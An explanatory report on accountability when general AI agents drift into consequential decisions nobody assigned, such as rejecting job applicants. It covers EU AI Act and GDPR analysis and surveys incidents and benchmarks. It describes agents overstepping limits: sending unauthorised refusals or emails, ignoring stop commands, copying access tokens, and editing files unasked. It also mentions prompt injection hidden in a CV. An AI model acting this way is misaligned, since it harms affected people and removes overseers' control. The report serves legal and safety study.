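# Who is responsible when a general AI agent makes a high-stakes decision nobody assigned to it

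## How a general agent comes to make a decision nobody assigned to it

A general agent is an AI system that pursues open-ended goals over many steps, uses tools such as email, files and a browser, and was not built for a single use. Businesses and public bodies now give such agents ordinary office work. Some of this work involves consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, care, benefits or another important service. A responsible person or firm makes a designation when it chooses a particular system for a particular kind of decision. An undesignated decision is a consequential decision that an agent makes or materially shapes without a designation, and drift is the agent's unprompted move from its assigned task into an undesignated decision. Responsibility for these decisions is hard to assign in law and ethics because both tend to start with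 who chose the system for the job.

In an invented case, an office manager tells the firm's office agent on a Friday to "clear the jobs inbox and fill next week's interview slots". The agent finds 240 applications in the inbox and 12 free slots in the calendar. The manager gave no selection criteria, so the agent makes up its own from the job advertisement and from what its model learned in training about employers' preferences. It looks for relevant experience, a short commute and no long gaps in the work history. It ranks the applicants, invites the top 12 and sends the other 228 a refusal, because it takes clearing the inbox to mean answering every application. On Monday the manager finds an empty inbox and a full calendar. Nobody at the firm chose the agent to select staff, and nobody there knows that some applicants missed out on an interview because they had spent a year looking after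 a sick parent.

Two shorter cases, also invented, follow the same pattern. A retailer tells its support agent to cut refund losses, and the agent starts closing the accounts of customers who often ask for refunds. A clinic's agent for keeping mail in order ends up deciding which patients' messages can wait until after the weekend. Real events can be much smaller and still affect a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, relayed a news report of an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class for its own user.

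### Where the decision enters

A simple chatbot stops after it answers, whereas an agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes the task or needs something from a person. To act, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, for something such as a mailbox search. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step.

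In the recruitment case, the agent's goal is the sentence the manager wrote. Its first plan is probably harmless: read the mailbox, read the calendar, and match people to times. The plan fails when one tool call returns 240 applications and another returns 12 slots, which leaves twenty people for every slot. The agent then adds a step the manager never mentioned, ranking the applicants, and because ranking needs criteria, it writes some. It makes the decision during this planning, before it sends any email, and everything afterwards looks like clerical work. Someone who later read through the tool calls would find searches, calendar entries and sent mail, and quite possibly no step with the word "reject" in it.

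The office agent could have paused when it found 240 applications for 12 slots and asked how the manager wanted to choose. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel receipts, a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, but the agent has no record of what the cap is and might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations, and it distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. It also acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Hiring criteria seem an obvious matter of preference to a human reader, but an agent halfway through a scheduling job can mistake them for a missing detail and fill it in from the job advertisement.

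### Routes into the decision

The most familiar route is a vague instruction. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out that traditional programmers had to set out each step in detail, whereas language models let people describe a task far more loosely. That looseness is much of what customers are paying for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in four other countries, lists the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems. But somebody or something has to fill in the missing details. An instruction to "clear" the inbox could mean file the applications, acknowledge them or refuse them. In a household example from Anthropic's *Our framework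 for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), a user asks an agent to "organize my files" and it deletes what it takes for duplicates and rebuilds the folder structure.

Sometimes the goal itself requires a decision as a subtask, and better wording does not prevent this. An agent told to "fill 12 slots from 240 applications" has to choose among people, however it reads the instruction. A target for reducing refund losses works similarly. A few customers make many of the claims, so closing their accounts is an effective way to meet the target. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes two typical moves of this sort under the name "objective drift". The agent carries out an action it was only meant to recommend, or it turns a temporary measure into a standing policy. The support agent might do both, first by acting on its own list of suspicious accounts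 and then by applying the same cut-off every night.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how one step can lead an agent to take another that nobody authorised. In its illustration, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email has all it needs in the contact record, but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. In the test tasks, a legitimate tool call returns ordinary background information that makes an unauthorised action seem like the natural next step, though nothing in it tells the agent to take that step. The researchers planted this information deliberately, so their results are a stress test and don't show how often this happens in offices. Most of what they observed is excessive data gathering, which is quite different from refusing people jobs. But one of their categories does fit that case, the "implicit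 red line", which is a high-risk action that a reasonable professional would confirm first, even where no rule forbids it. This category matters because the office agent may have had formal permission for everything it did, including reading the mailbox, writing to the calendar and sending mail.

An agent can also end up making a decision nobody assigned to it because its permissions accumulate. The clinic's agent might have begun by sorting invoices from newsletters. It did this well, so someone connected the patients' mailbox, and later someone else let it move messages into a folder called "next week". Nobody ever decided that software should triage patients. Some of the people the ICO consulted expect access to widen gradually in this way once a system has been shown to work, and the Australian guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access whose permissions the organisation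 evaluated only at initial deployment. Supervision can loosen as access grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, against more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5%, so they had changed how they supervised it, not simply stopped. But they are mostly programmers watching their own work, and a receptionist with a mail agent running in the background has less reason to check it.

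*Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that an agent on a schedule stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The same work cites a survey for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but warns that the figures are rough.

The remaining route is delegation, since some agents create subagents and give them parts of the job. Suppose the office agent hands the 240 files to a subagent with the request "suggest 12 strong candidates". The subagent suggests 12 names, and the office agent treats the list as final and rejects everyone else. Together, the two steps amount to a decision to reject 228 people, though neither looks like one. The Australian guidance describes agents that pass ambiguous subtasks back and forth while agents further down the line accept faulty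 outputs as true. Anthropic acknowledges that users find work divided among subagents harder to follow, because it no longer appears as a single thread of actions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to this way of talking. They argue that a system's purpose cannot widen by itself, because the instructions and tools people give it strictly limit what it can do. If it reaches data it did not need, a human developer failed to restrict access. This seems right about prevention, since the office agent could not have refused anyone unless a person had given it permission to send email. The argument is weaker about choice, because that permission covers 228 thank-you notes as well as 228 refusals, and whoever granted it may not have thought about selecting staff at all. Osmond and Jego also say that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable by the original developer,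 which is hard to reconcile with treating every overreach as something a developer should have prevented.

### What separates drift from its neighbours

The recruitment case would have been deliberate repurposing if the manager had typed "pick the best 12 and turn the rest down". The manager would then have chosen to use a general office tool for selection, perhaps in breach of company policy, and an investigator could identify who made that choice. If the manager had told the agent to find pretexts for refusing older applicants, the case would have been malicious misuse, because the harm would have been the aim.

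The decision might also come from outside the firm. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV that tells any AI system reading it to invite this candidate and refuse the others. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material the agent has to process. To the manager, the result might look identical to drift, with the same full calendar and the same refusals, but here someone caused it deliberately.

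An error inside an assigned task is different again. If the firm had bought the agent to screen applicants and it misread a foreign degree, the decision would be bad, but the agent would have been properly designated to make it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Pricing was part of the agent's job, and it did it badly, repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost.

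Some cases are less clear. If the manager notices the refusals in March, says nothing, and types the same instruction in April, the April refusals look much more like the manager's choice, although no one ever announced one. It is hard to say how much a person must know before silence amounts to designation. A manager might also type the same sentence knowing from the start that 240 people had applied, and keep it vague to avoid writing down the criteria.

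### Who can see what

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Different parties often control different layers, and none of them has a full view of the agent. In the recruitment case, the layers and the parties that control them are roughly as follows.

| Party | In the recruitment case | What it can see | What it can change |
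|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the underlying model | Requests to the model, often without their setting | How readily the model stops to ask |
| Agent provider | The firm that sells the office agent under its own name | The product's design, and usage data if customers share it | Built-in instructions, available tools, default approvals |
| Deployer | The employer, which uses the agent under its own authority | Its mailboxes, its logs, the complaints it receives | Which accounts the agent can reach, and whether to use it at all |
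| Individual user | The office manager | The instruction and whatever the agent reports back | The wording, the approvals, the stop button |
| Affected person | A refused applicant | One email | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, a complaint |

Model developers see less of how their models are used than outsiders tend to assume. Anthropic has no reliable way to group a business customer's separate requests into one session, so its study examined tool calls individually and could not tell whether a human later reviewed the result. It can follow whole sessions in its own coding product. The agent provider knows its product but cannot know every use of it. For platforms that customers can use for any purpose, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says the provider must either exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare through both contracts and technical restrictions,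 or design for the most demanding rules that a foreseeable use would bring.

The deployer is therefore best placed to see what the agent does, at least in principle. It holds the mailbox and the logs, and it can refuse to deploy the agent. But practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) report that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision, and they worry about agents that keep running with no clear human owner to switch them off. A deployer can also become the agent's developer. Osmond and Jego give the example of a deployer that in effect builds the agent itself by taking a freely available model, running it in a loop and connecting it to a live database.

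The applicant is in the worst position to know that an agent made the decision, because a refusal from an agent reads like one from a person. The ICO warns of "invisible processing", where people do not know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights over it.

This creates an accountability gap, because many legal duties depend on a designation that nobody made in these cases. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the substantive obligations in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent intended for screening CVs must meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while one intended for summarising meeting notes has only transparency duties under the Act, even if, as Nannini and colleagues stress, the technology is identical. The office agent started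 the afternoon as a tool for mail and calendars and had screened 240 people by the end of it, but neither its provider nor the employer nor the manager had made the choice that would ordinarily trigger those requirements. Some duties apply without such a choice. The ICO holds that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information, however autonomous its agents are. But people can check a selection system for bias before using it, or appoint someone to oversee it, only if they know they have one.

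## When sorting or filtering people counts as a decision

An employer whose office agent has refused 228 people may well argue that the agent decided nothing. The manager asked for a clear inbox, the agent filed and answered the mail, and a person was always going to choose whom to hire after the interviews. If that is right, nobody has to answer for an undesignated decision, because there was none. Two EU laws are relevant to this defence. Under the AI Act, it matters how far a system's output affects a decision, whoever formally makes it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone.

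### Why a shortlist can settle the outcome

A system has material influence when its output affects the substance of a decision, even if a human formally makes that decision. The idea comes from the AI Act. Under recital 53, a system has no material influence if it doesn't change the substance of a decision, and therefore its outcome, whether a person or software makes the decision. So it doesn't help the employer much that a person would have made the final choice.

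Suppose the agent had refused nobody and had only given the manager a list of 12 names from the 240 applicants. The manager interviews all 12 and hires the person the agent ranked ninth. The manager has exercised real judgement over those 12, but no human has judged the other 228, whose files stayed closed. If the agent shortlists someone unsuitable, the interview will probably show it, but if it leaves off the best applicant, the firm never meets that person and never learns of the mistake. A ranked list of all 240 would be somewhat less restrictive, since the manager could read to the bottom, but a manager with 12 interview slots has little reason to read past the first few dozen names.

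### The Commission's draft tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest official account of when handling applications becomes judging applicants. It covers Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and selection. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The tests that follow assume that the provider intended the office agent for recruitment, which must be established separately.

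The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but there was no sign of one in early December. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the guidelines. The high-risk duties start to apply to stand-alone systems only on 2 December 2027.

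According to the European Commission, whether a recruiter signs off a recruitment tool's results has no effect on whether the use falls within Annex III. A provider also cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a requirement for human involvement, because human oversight is one of the duties that the category imposes. The person's role counts only as evidence of what the system does. For instance, if a recruiter reads and assesses every file, that may help to show that the software only prepares the files.

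Article 6(3) of the Act contains four exemptions, and a system needs to meet only one. The provider assesses its own system, but the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they remove systems from rules that protect fundamental rights.

- **A narrow procedural task.** This covers work such as changing a file's format, detecting duplicates or sorting school applications by the year group applied for. It does not cover scoring or ranking, or even labelling files "useful" and "less useful", since each of those involves a value judgement.
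- **Improving completed human work.** The system may flag contradictions in a finished report, for example. It may not replace the result with a materially different one.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** An audit of anonymised hiring records qualifies. The system may point out a discrepancy in a completed assessment, but a person must properly review the case before anything changes.
- **A preparatory task.** Indexing, searching and linking files come before the assessment and leave it to someone else. A note of the relevant rules is still preparation, but a recommendation about a particular applicant is not.

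None of the four applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but it becomes profiling when it involves predicting something about them, or assessing or judging them. The Commission treats one of its examples, a background-check tool that flags things like unexplained employment gaps, as profiling and therefore as high-risk. The office agent also marked applicants down for unexplained employment gaps.

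The European Commission's draft places systems that process job applications on a continuum. At one end, a system converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight. At the other, it produces suitability scores, or competence profiles on which a shortlist depends. For systems in between, the draft's rule is that "analysis that influences access to later stages operates de facto as filtering". Evaluation likewise counts if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by laying out a shortlist or giving some applicants priority, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. The word "appreciably" is open to interpretation, and Colorado and California set their own thresholds, but on any sensible reading, a list that decides which 12 of 240 people get an interview appreciably influences the process.

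Several of the exempt examples are close to what the manager probably had in mind on Friday. Tools that organise CVs in a searchable database or acknowledge applications by email are exempt. So is an interview scheduler, because it only matches calendars and has no part in choosing candidates. The office agent could have kept to scheduling if 12 people had applied, but not with 240. It also wrote its own criteria. The Commission exempts a tool that drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications, but not one that works out the necessary qualifications itself.

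### When a score is the decision

The GDPR matters more than the AI Act to anyone refused this year because it already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Human involvement does not change the AI Act's categories, but it can take a case outside Article 22 if it is meaningful, and a token click should not be enough. A refused applicant can most easily show that the effect is significant enough, because recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

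In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice dealt with a situation where a person takes the last step. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from the agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain. It disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

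The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every instance. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would have to give an explanation it could not provide because it did not know how the score was calculated.

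If the manager had simply invited the top 12 names on the agent's list, the same reasoning would suggest that the ranking was the decision. The cases differ in that SCHUFA passed its score to a separate firm, whereas the employer both runs the agent and makes the invitations. The employer therefore can't point to another firm as the decision-maker, and the gap in legal protection that troubled the Court is smaller. Still, the Court read "decision" broadly, and it would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by doing in-house what the article would cover if two companies shared the work.

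In the original case, where the agent also sent the refusals, the employer can't even rely on the manager's involvement. It would need one of Article 22's exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Sending in a CV is not explicit consent to automated selection. The employer might argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract because nobody could read 240 applications over a weekend. Even then, it would have to give each applicant a way to obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. An employer that doesn't know its agent is selecting people won't have set up any of these safeguards.

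### The jobs inbox in five steps

The tests give different results for different steps of an inbox agent's work. The table shows the results for each step separately, on the assumption that no person checks the agent's output unless otherwise noted.

| Step | Material influence on who gets an interview | Article 6(3) exemption | Profiling | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert files to one format | None | Yes, procedural or preparatory | No | Does not apply |
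| Sort by vacancy | None, if applicants named the vacancy | Yes, procedural | No | Does not apply |
| Flag missing documents | None, if the agent asks for them and waits; strong, if it drops the file | Yes, while the flag leads only to a request | No | Applies if dropping the file ends the application |
| Rank applicants | Strong | None | Yes | Applies if the manager draws strongly on the ranking |
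| Send refusals | Strong, if the agent chose the names; none, if a person did | None for the agent's own choices; procedural if it sends a person's | Only through the ranking behind it | Applies if the agent chose the names |

The tasks in the second and third rows can turn into decisions. Some applicants write to a general address without naming a job, and an agent that guesses which vacancy would suit them has begun to evaluate them. The European Commission exempts a system that flags incomplete forms so that they can go back to the applicant. But if the office agent emails someone on Friday evening to ask for a missing certificate and fills the last slot on Saturday morning, a certificate that arrives on Sunday is too late, and the applicant has been excluded without a formal rejection.

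In the last row, by contrast, sending refusals is ordinary secretarial work if a person has chosen the names, although it looks like the decisive act and is the only one the applicant sees. The choice is made in the ranking. Sending the refusals makes it final, because the manager can no longer reconsider on Monday.

The Commission's draft treats several components as one system where they jointly have a material influence on a decision about an individual, so an employer may not be able to defend itself by pointing out that most of the steps in such a table are harmless. The draft expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. File conversion therefore loses its exemption if it is part of the same arrangement as the ranking. The rule also covers the subagent that merely "suggests" 12 names. A converter can keep its exemption if it is genuinely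 separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. It is hard to see what would be separable in a general agent that does everything in one run.

### Who answers as controller

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or body that determines why and how to process personal data. An AI agent cannot be a controller, because the definition covers only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. In the jobs case, the employer is the controller because it collected the applications to hire someone and chose the agent to process them. The manager acts under the employer's authority, so they would not ordinarily be a separate controller.

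The firm is still the controller even though nobody there determined that a short commute should count in an applicant's favour, because a controller does not have to plan every operation. The firm's purpose was to fill a job, and ranking applicants serves that purpose. If an employer stopped being the controller whenever its agent improvised, applicants would have nobody to demand an explanation from, a gap much like the one the Court refused to accept in SCHUFA. The ICO takes the same position for the UK.

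The agent provider is usually a processor, which handles data for the controller and on the controller's instructions. It becomes a controller if it starts to determine the purposes and means of processing itself, for example by using applicants' CVs to develop its own product. Under SCHUFA, an outside screening company that scores applicants for employers may itself be making the decisions, and would then be responsible under Article 22 for its scores.

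Purpose limitation is the GDPR rule that an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not go on to use it in ways incompatible with them. It does little for the refused applicants, because they sent their CVs to be assessed and the agent used them for that. The rule would help if the agent had searched the firm's customer complaints for their names. It is more useful against the retailer's support agent, which uses records that customers supplied to get refunds to close their accounts. Whether that use is compatible depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, what customers could reasonably expect and how badly the new use affects them. Checking for fraudulent claims might be compatible, but closing people's accounts only because they return a lot of shoes probably would not be.

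The retailer's case also shows why the two laws need to be checked separately. The agent's output determines who keeps an account, so its influence is material, but Annex III is a closed list that doesn't include ordinary retail accounts. Article 22 has no list of sectors, so whether it applies here depends on whether losing the account affects the customer seriously enough. At the clinic, waiting until Monday matters little for a routine form request but is serious for a message about chest pain, and the difference may not be clear until the agent has sorted the messages. The messages also contain health data, and Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on such data unless the patient explicitly consents or a law allows them on grounds of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

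### Reform of Article 22

EU legislators are negotiating changes to these rules but have not adopted them. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have reworded Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May went back to the language of a right, but its explanatory recital kept the Commission's idea that a controller may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would help an employer with 240 applications, though the employer would still owe applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result.

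The May draft would also extend the duty of data protection by design to processors, and so to many agent providers, but the controller would remain solely responsible for determining purposes and means. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. In mid-November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned. For now, the version of Article 22 that applied in SCHUFA remains in force.

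### The applications nobody opened

In another version of the jobs case, the agent opens the applications in order of arrival, invites each applicant who meets the advertised requirements, and stops when the calendar is full. It ranks nobody and refuses nobody. If it fills the twelfth and last slot from the thirty-first application, it has invited 12 people, read and passed over 19, and left 209 unread.

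The 19 applicants are straightforward. The agent compared them with the advertisement and judged that they fell short, which is evaluation even if it never writes to them. The employer's best argument concerns the 209, because the agent formed no view of them, their messages are still there, and a human recruiter in a hurry might have done the same.

The argument probably fails under the draft guidelines. The European Commission counts giving certain applicants priority as a form of influence, and Annex III refers to the "selection" of people, which fairly describes taking 12 out of 240 by any method. The draft also treats an omission as a decision where it has material effects, citing case law in which a failure to promote someone was a legally relevant determination. But that passage is about existing employees, so it supports the point for applicants only by analogy.

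Article 22 is harder to apply. It does not require profiling, so it doesn't matter that the agent never evaluated the 209 applicants. But it does require a decision, and it is debatable whether the agent made one about the person who sent the two-hundredth message when it stopped at the thirty-first. A sensible answer would depend on whether that person still had a chance when a human could next act. If the agent reports on Monday that 209 applications are unread and the interviews can still be changed, the manager can decide what to do about them. If it archives the messages because it was told to clear the inbox, and reports only that all 12 slots are full, it has in practice turned those people down.

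## What is known about agents going beyond their task

Incident databases, court filings and laboratory reports apparently contain no clear real case like the jobs inbox, where a general agent given ordinary office work began selecting or refusing people on its own. They do describe agents that overstepped and disputes about hiring software. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have measured how often agents exceed other kinds of task, and how well AI systems select people when told to.

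### Cases on record

Hiring cases that reach the public tend to involve software that an employer bought for hiring and assigned to that work. The AI Incident Database's *Job applicants* page includes McDonald's recruitment platform, McHire, and a proposed class action from January 2026, in which two Californians accuse Eightfold of secretly scoring applicants for employers such as PayPal and Microsoft. The class action against Workday also concerns tools sold for hiring.

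In recorded incidents, general agents tend to mishandle their own users' mail or files. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had tried to delete emails from a connected inbox despite an instruction to seek approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent kept going despite repeated commands to stop, until Yue shut it down on its host computer. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. An office agent could lose a rule such as "never write to applicants" in the same way.

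The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a personal assistant sent emails without its testers' consent and kept reading their inboxes after they had withdrawn access. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that an agent's code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool. None of these agents chose among people, but an agent that can send mail without permission could also send 228 refusals. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list came closer to an undesignated decision, though only a place in a class was at stake.

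Developers also report overreach, mostly in programming. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites two such reports. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Moonshot found that its model Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a user's intent is ambiguous.

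The closest evidence from actual hiring is an interview study of 22 recruiters in the United States, conducted between September and December 2025 (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026). The recruiters maintained that they made the decisions, but they used generative AI to define job qualifications, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates had said. *Resume-ing Control* concludes that AI had become an "invisible architect" of the choice. Fourteen of the 22 mentioned ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. If ChatGPT works out what a job requires and a recruiter then screens against its list, it may well have material influence on who gets through, even if the firm never chose it to judge anyone. The recruiters asked for each of these outputs, so this isn't drift, but it does suggest that people can hand over part of a selection decision without thinking of it as a decision.

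### Why real cases could stay hidden

The manager in the jobs case sees a full calendar and the applicant sees an ordinary refusal, so neither has a reason to report anything. Even research based on complete logs usually depends on somebody objecting. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real programming sessions and counted a problem only where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Of the problems that the logs showed being resolved, 91% needed explicit pushback and the agent corrected only 3% itself. A programmer usually has to live with the agent's mistakes and so has a reason to look for them, but the applicants harmed by an office agent's refusals never see the log.

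In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated taking a consequential step without asking as both serious and hard to catch. These ratings are partly guesswork, since many participants had never experienced the failures they were rating, and participants who had experienced them found them easier to notice. Users' memories are also an unreliable guide, since before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure they had experienced.

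### Agents that decide what belongs to a colleague

The test closest to the jobs inbox is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which puts an agent in an office job for a day. It contains 100 such days, set in simulated organisations where other language models play the colleagues. The work is technically easy, such as updating a schedule or answering mail, and the hard part is knowing what needs someone else's approval.

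In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent must rebuild the schedule, but it may not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best performer overall, did everything correctly in one of its three attempts. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule but also offered the advertiser a slot that nobody had approved. It tried to withdraw one of the offers after emailing it.

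The researchers ran 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and checked 566 things an agent had to do or avoid doing. The results below cover four kinds of check, some of which overlap.

| What the check asks of the agent | Passed, average of 11 models | Passed, three strongest configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work it can complete alone | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Staying within its remit and leaving others' decisions to them | 74.9% | 86.0% |
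| Weighing hazards and uncertainty before and during an action | 70.4% | 85.7% |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% | 74.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to decisions nobody assigned to the agent. The agents failed about a quarter of these checks, even though they could have found out what was expected from the material available to them. Stronger models did better. Extra reasoning helped less, cutting failures to do something required by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. The agents were also unreliable. Astra 6.2 completed 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% all three times, and an employer that runs the same agent every Friday needs it to work every time.

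Barres and colleagues also asked five of the models to judge finished workdays without seeing the checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the runs that had failed. In 39% of the lapses they let through, the judging model described the act that had failed the check and approved of it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 excused the television offer on the grounds that the slot was "hers to schedule". So agents may overstep partly because the underlying models misjudge whose decision it is. An office agent could similarly treat choosing interviewees as part of filling the calendar.

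These failure rates can't be applied to real offices. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which makes the set harder than an average day's work. Professionals who took the agent's role did worse than the average agent on most organisational checks, although they were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. In the television task, the agent could also use the advertiser's contract to identify who owned the decision. It would have no such document to consult if a manager had never thought about selection criteria.

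### Coding agents that do more than they were asked

Most of the remaining evidence comes from programming, where agents were adopted early and leave detailed logs. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which an agent and a developer were at odds, and in 10.2% of them the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative. This is a share of conflicts, not of all sessions. Agents repeatedly changed code when the developer had only asked a question, or did a much larger job than the one they were given. Some episodes were closer to the manager's vague instruction. In 27% of all episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess.

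Lim and Neo tested whether models make changes when users only ask questions. They took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one off partway and had another model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek replied that it was feasible and that it had already built it. Some of the edits changed only comments or notes, and the average overreach across all the researchers' tests was mild. Still, an office agent asked which applicants look strongest might invite them to interview without being told to.

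The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often an agent goes beyond its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted extra actions, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user had never mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took no out-of-scope actions when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to touch. When the researchers removed that statement and left the task unchanged, the rate rose to 17.1%. They suspect that agents given a declared scope check their actions against its text instead of working out the limits from the task. In the jobs case, the manager declared no scope.

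The benchmark covers 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs on four products. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unrequested actions much less often than more permissive products. This suggests that asking for approval helps, but the products differ in many other ways, so it may not explain the whole gap.

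Mittal and colleagues found similar complaints among 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. Of the 6,623 failures they identified, 7.5% involved agents working outside the task and 4.2% involved agents taking a consequential step without asking. Another 1.2% involved agents asking when they should have gone ahead. These shares reflect what people choose to post about, and the study found no correlation between a failure's share and how many of its 73 participants had experienced that failure.

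Applying these findings to decisions about people also calls for caution, because such decisions can be harder to reverse. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of the 16,118 problems, and 11 problems caused damage that was hard to reverse. Programmers can use version control to restore earlier files, but if an employer withdraws 228 job rejections, some of the applicants may already have accepted other jobs.

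### What happens as people hand over more

Users are giving agents more room to act. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. A later Anthropic study also supports this, finding that experienced users let the agent run with automatic approval about twice as often as new users. These figures measure agents' opportunity to go beyond their tasks, not how often they did so.

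In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models handle gradually escalating requests, using 157 sequences of office tasks. Most sequences begin with harmless edits to files and later include a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a software release policy. The researchers counted a failure only if the file ended up in a state they had defined in advance as unsafe. The models failed in 44.4% of the scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In the 20 sequences based on contexts that the AI Act treats as high-risk, which include employment, failure rates ranged from 10% to 100% across models. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026.

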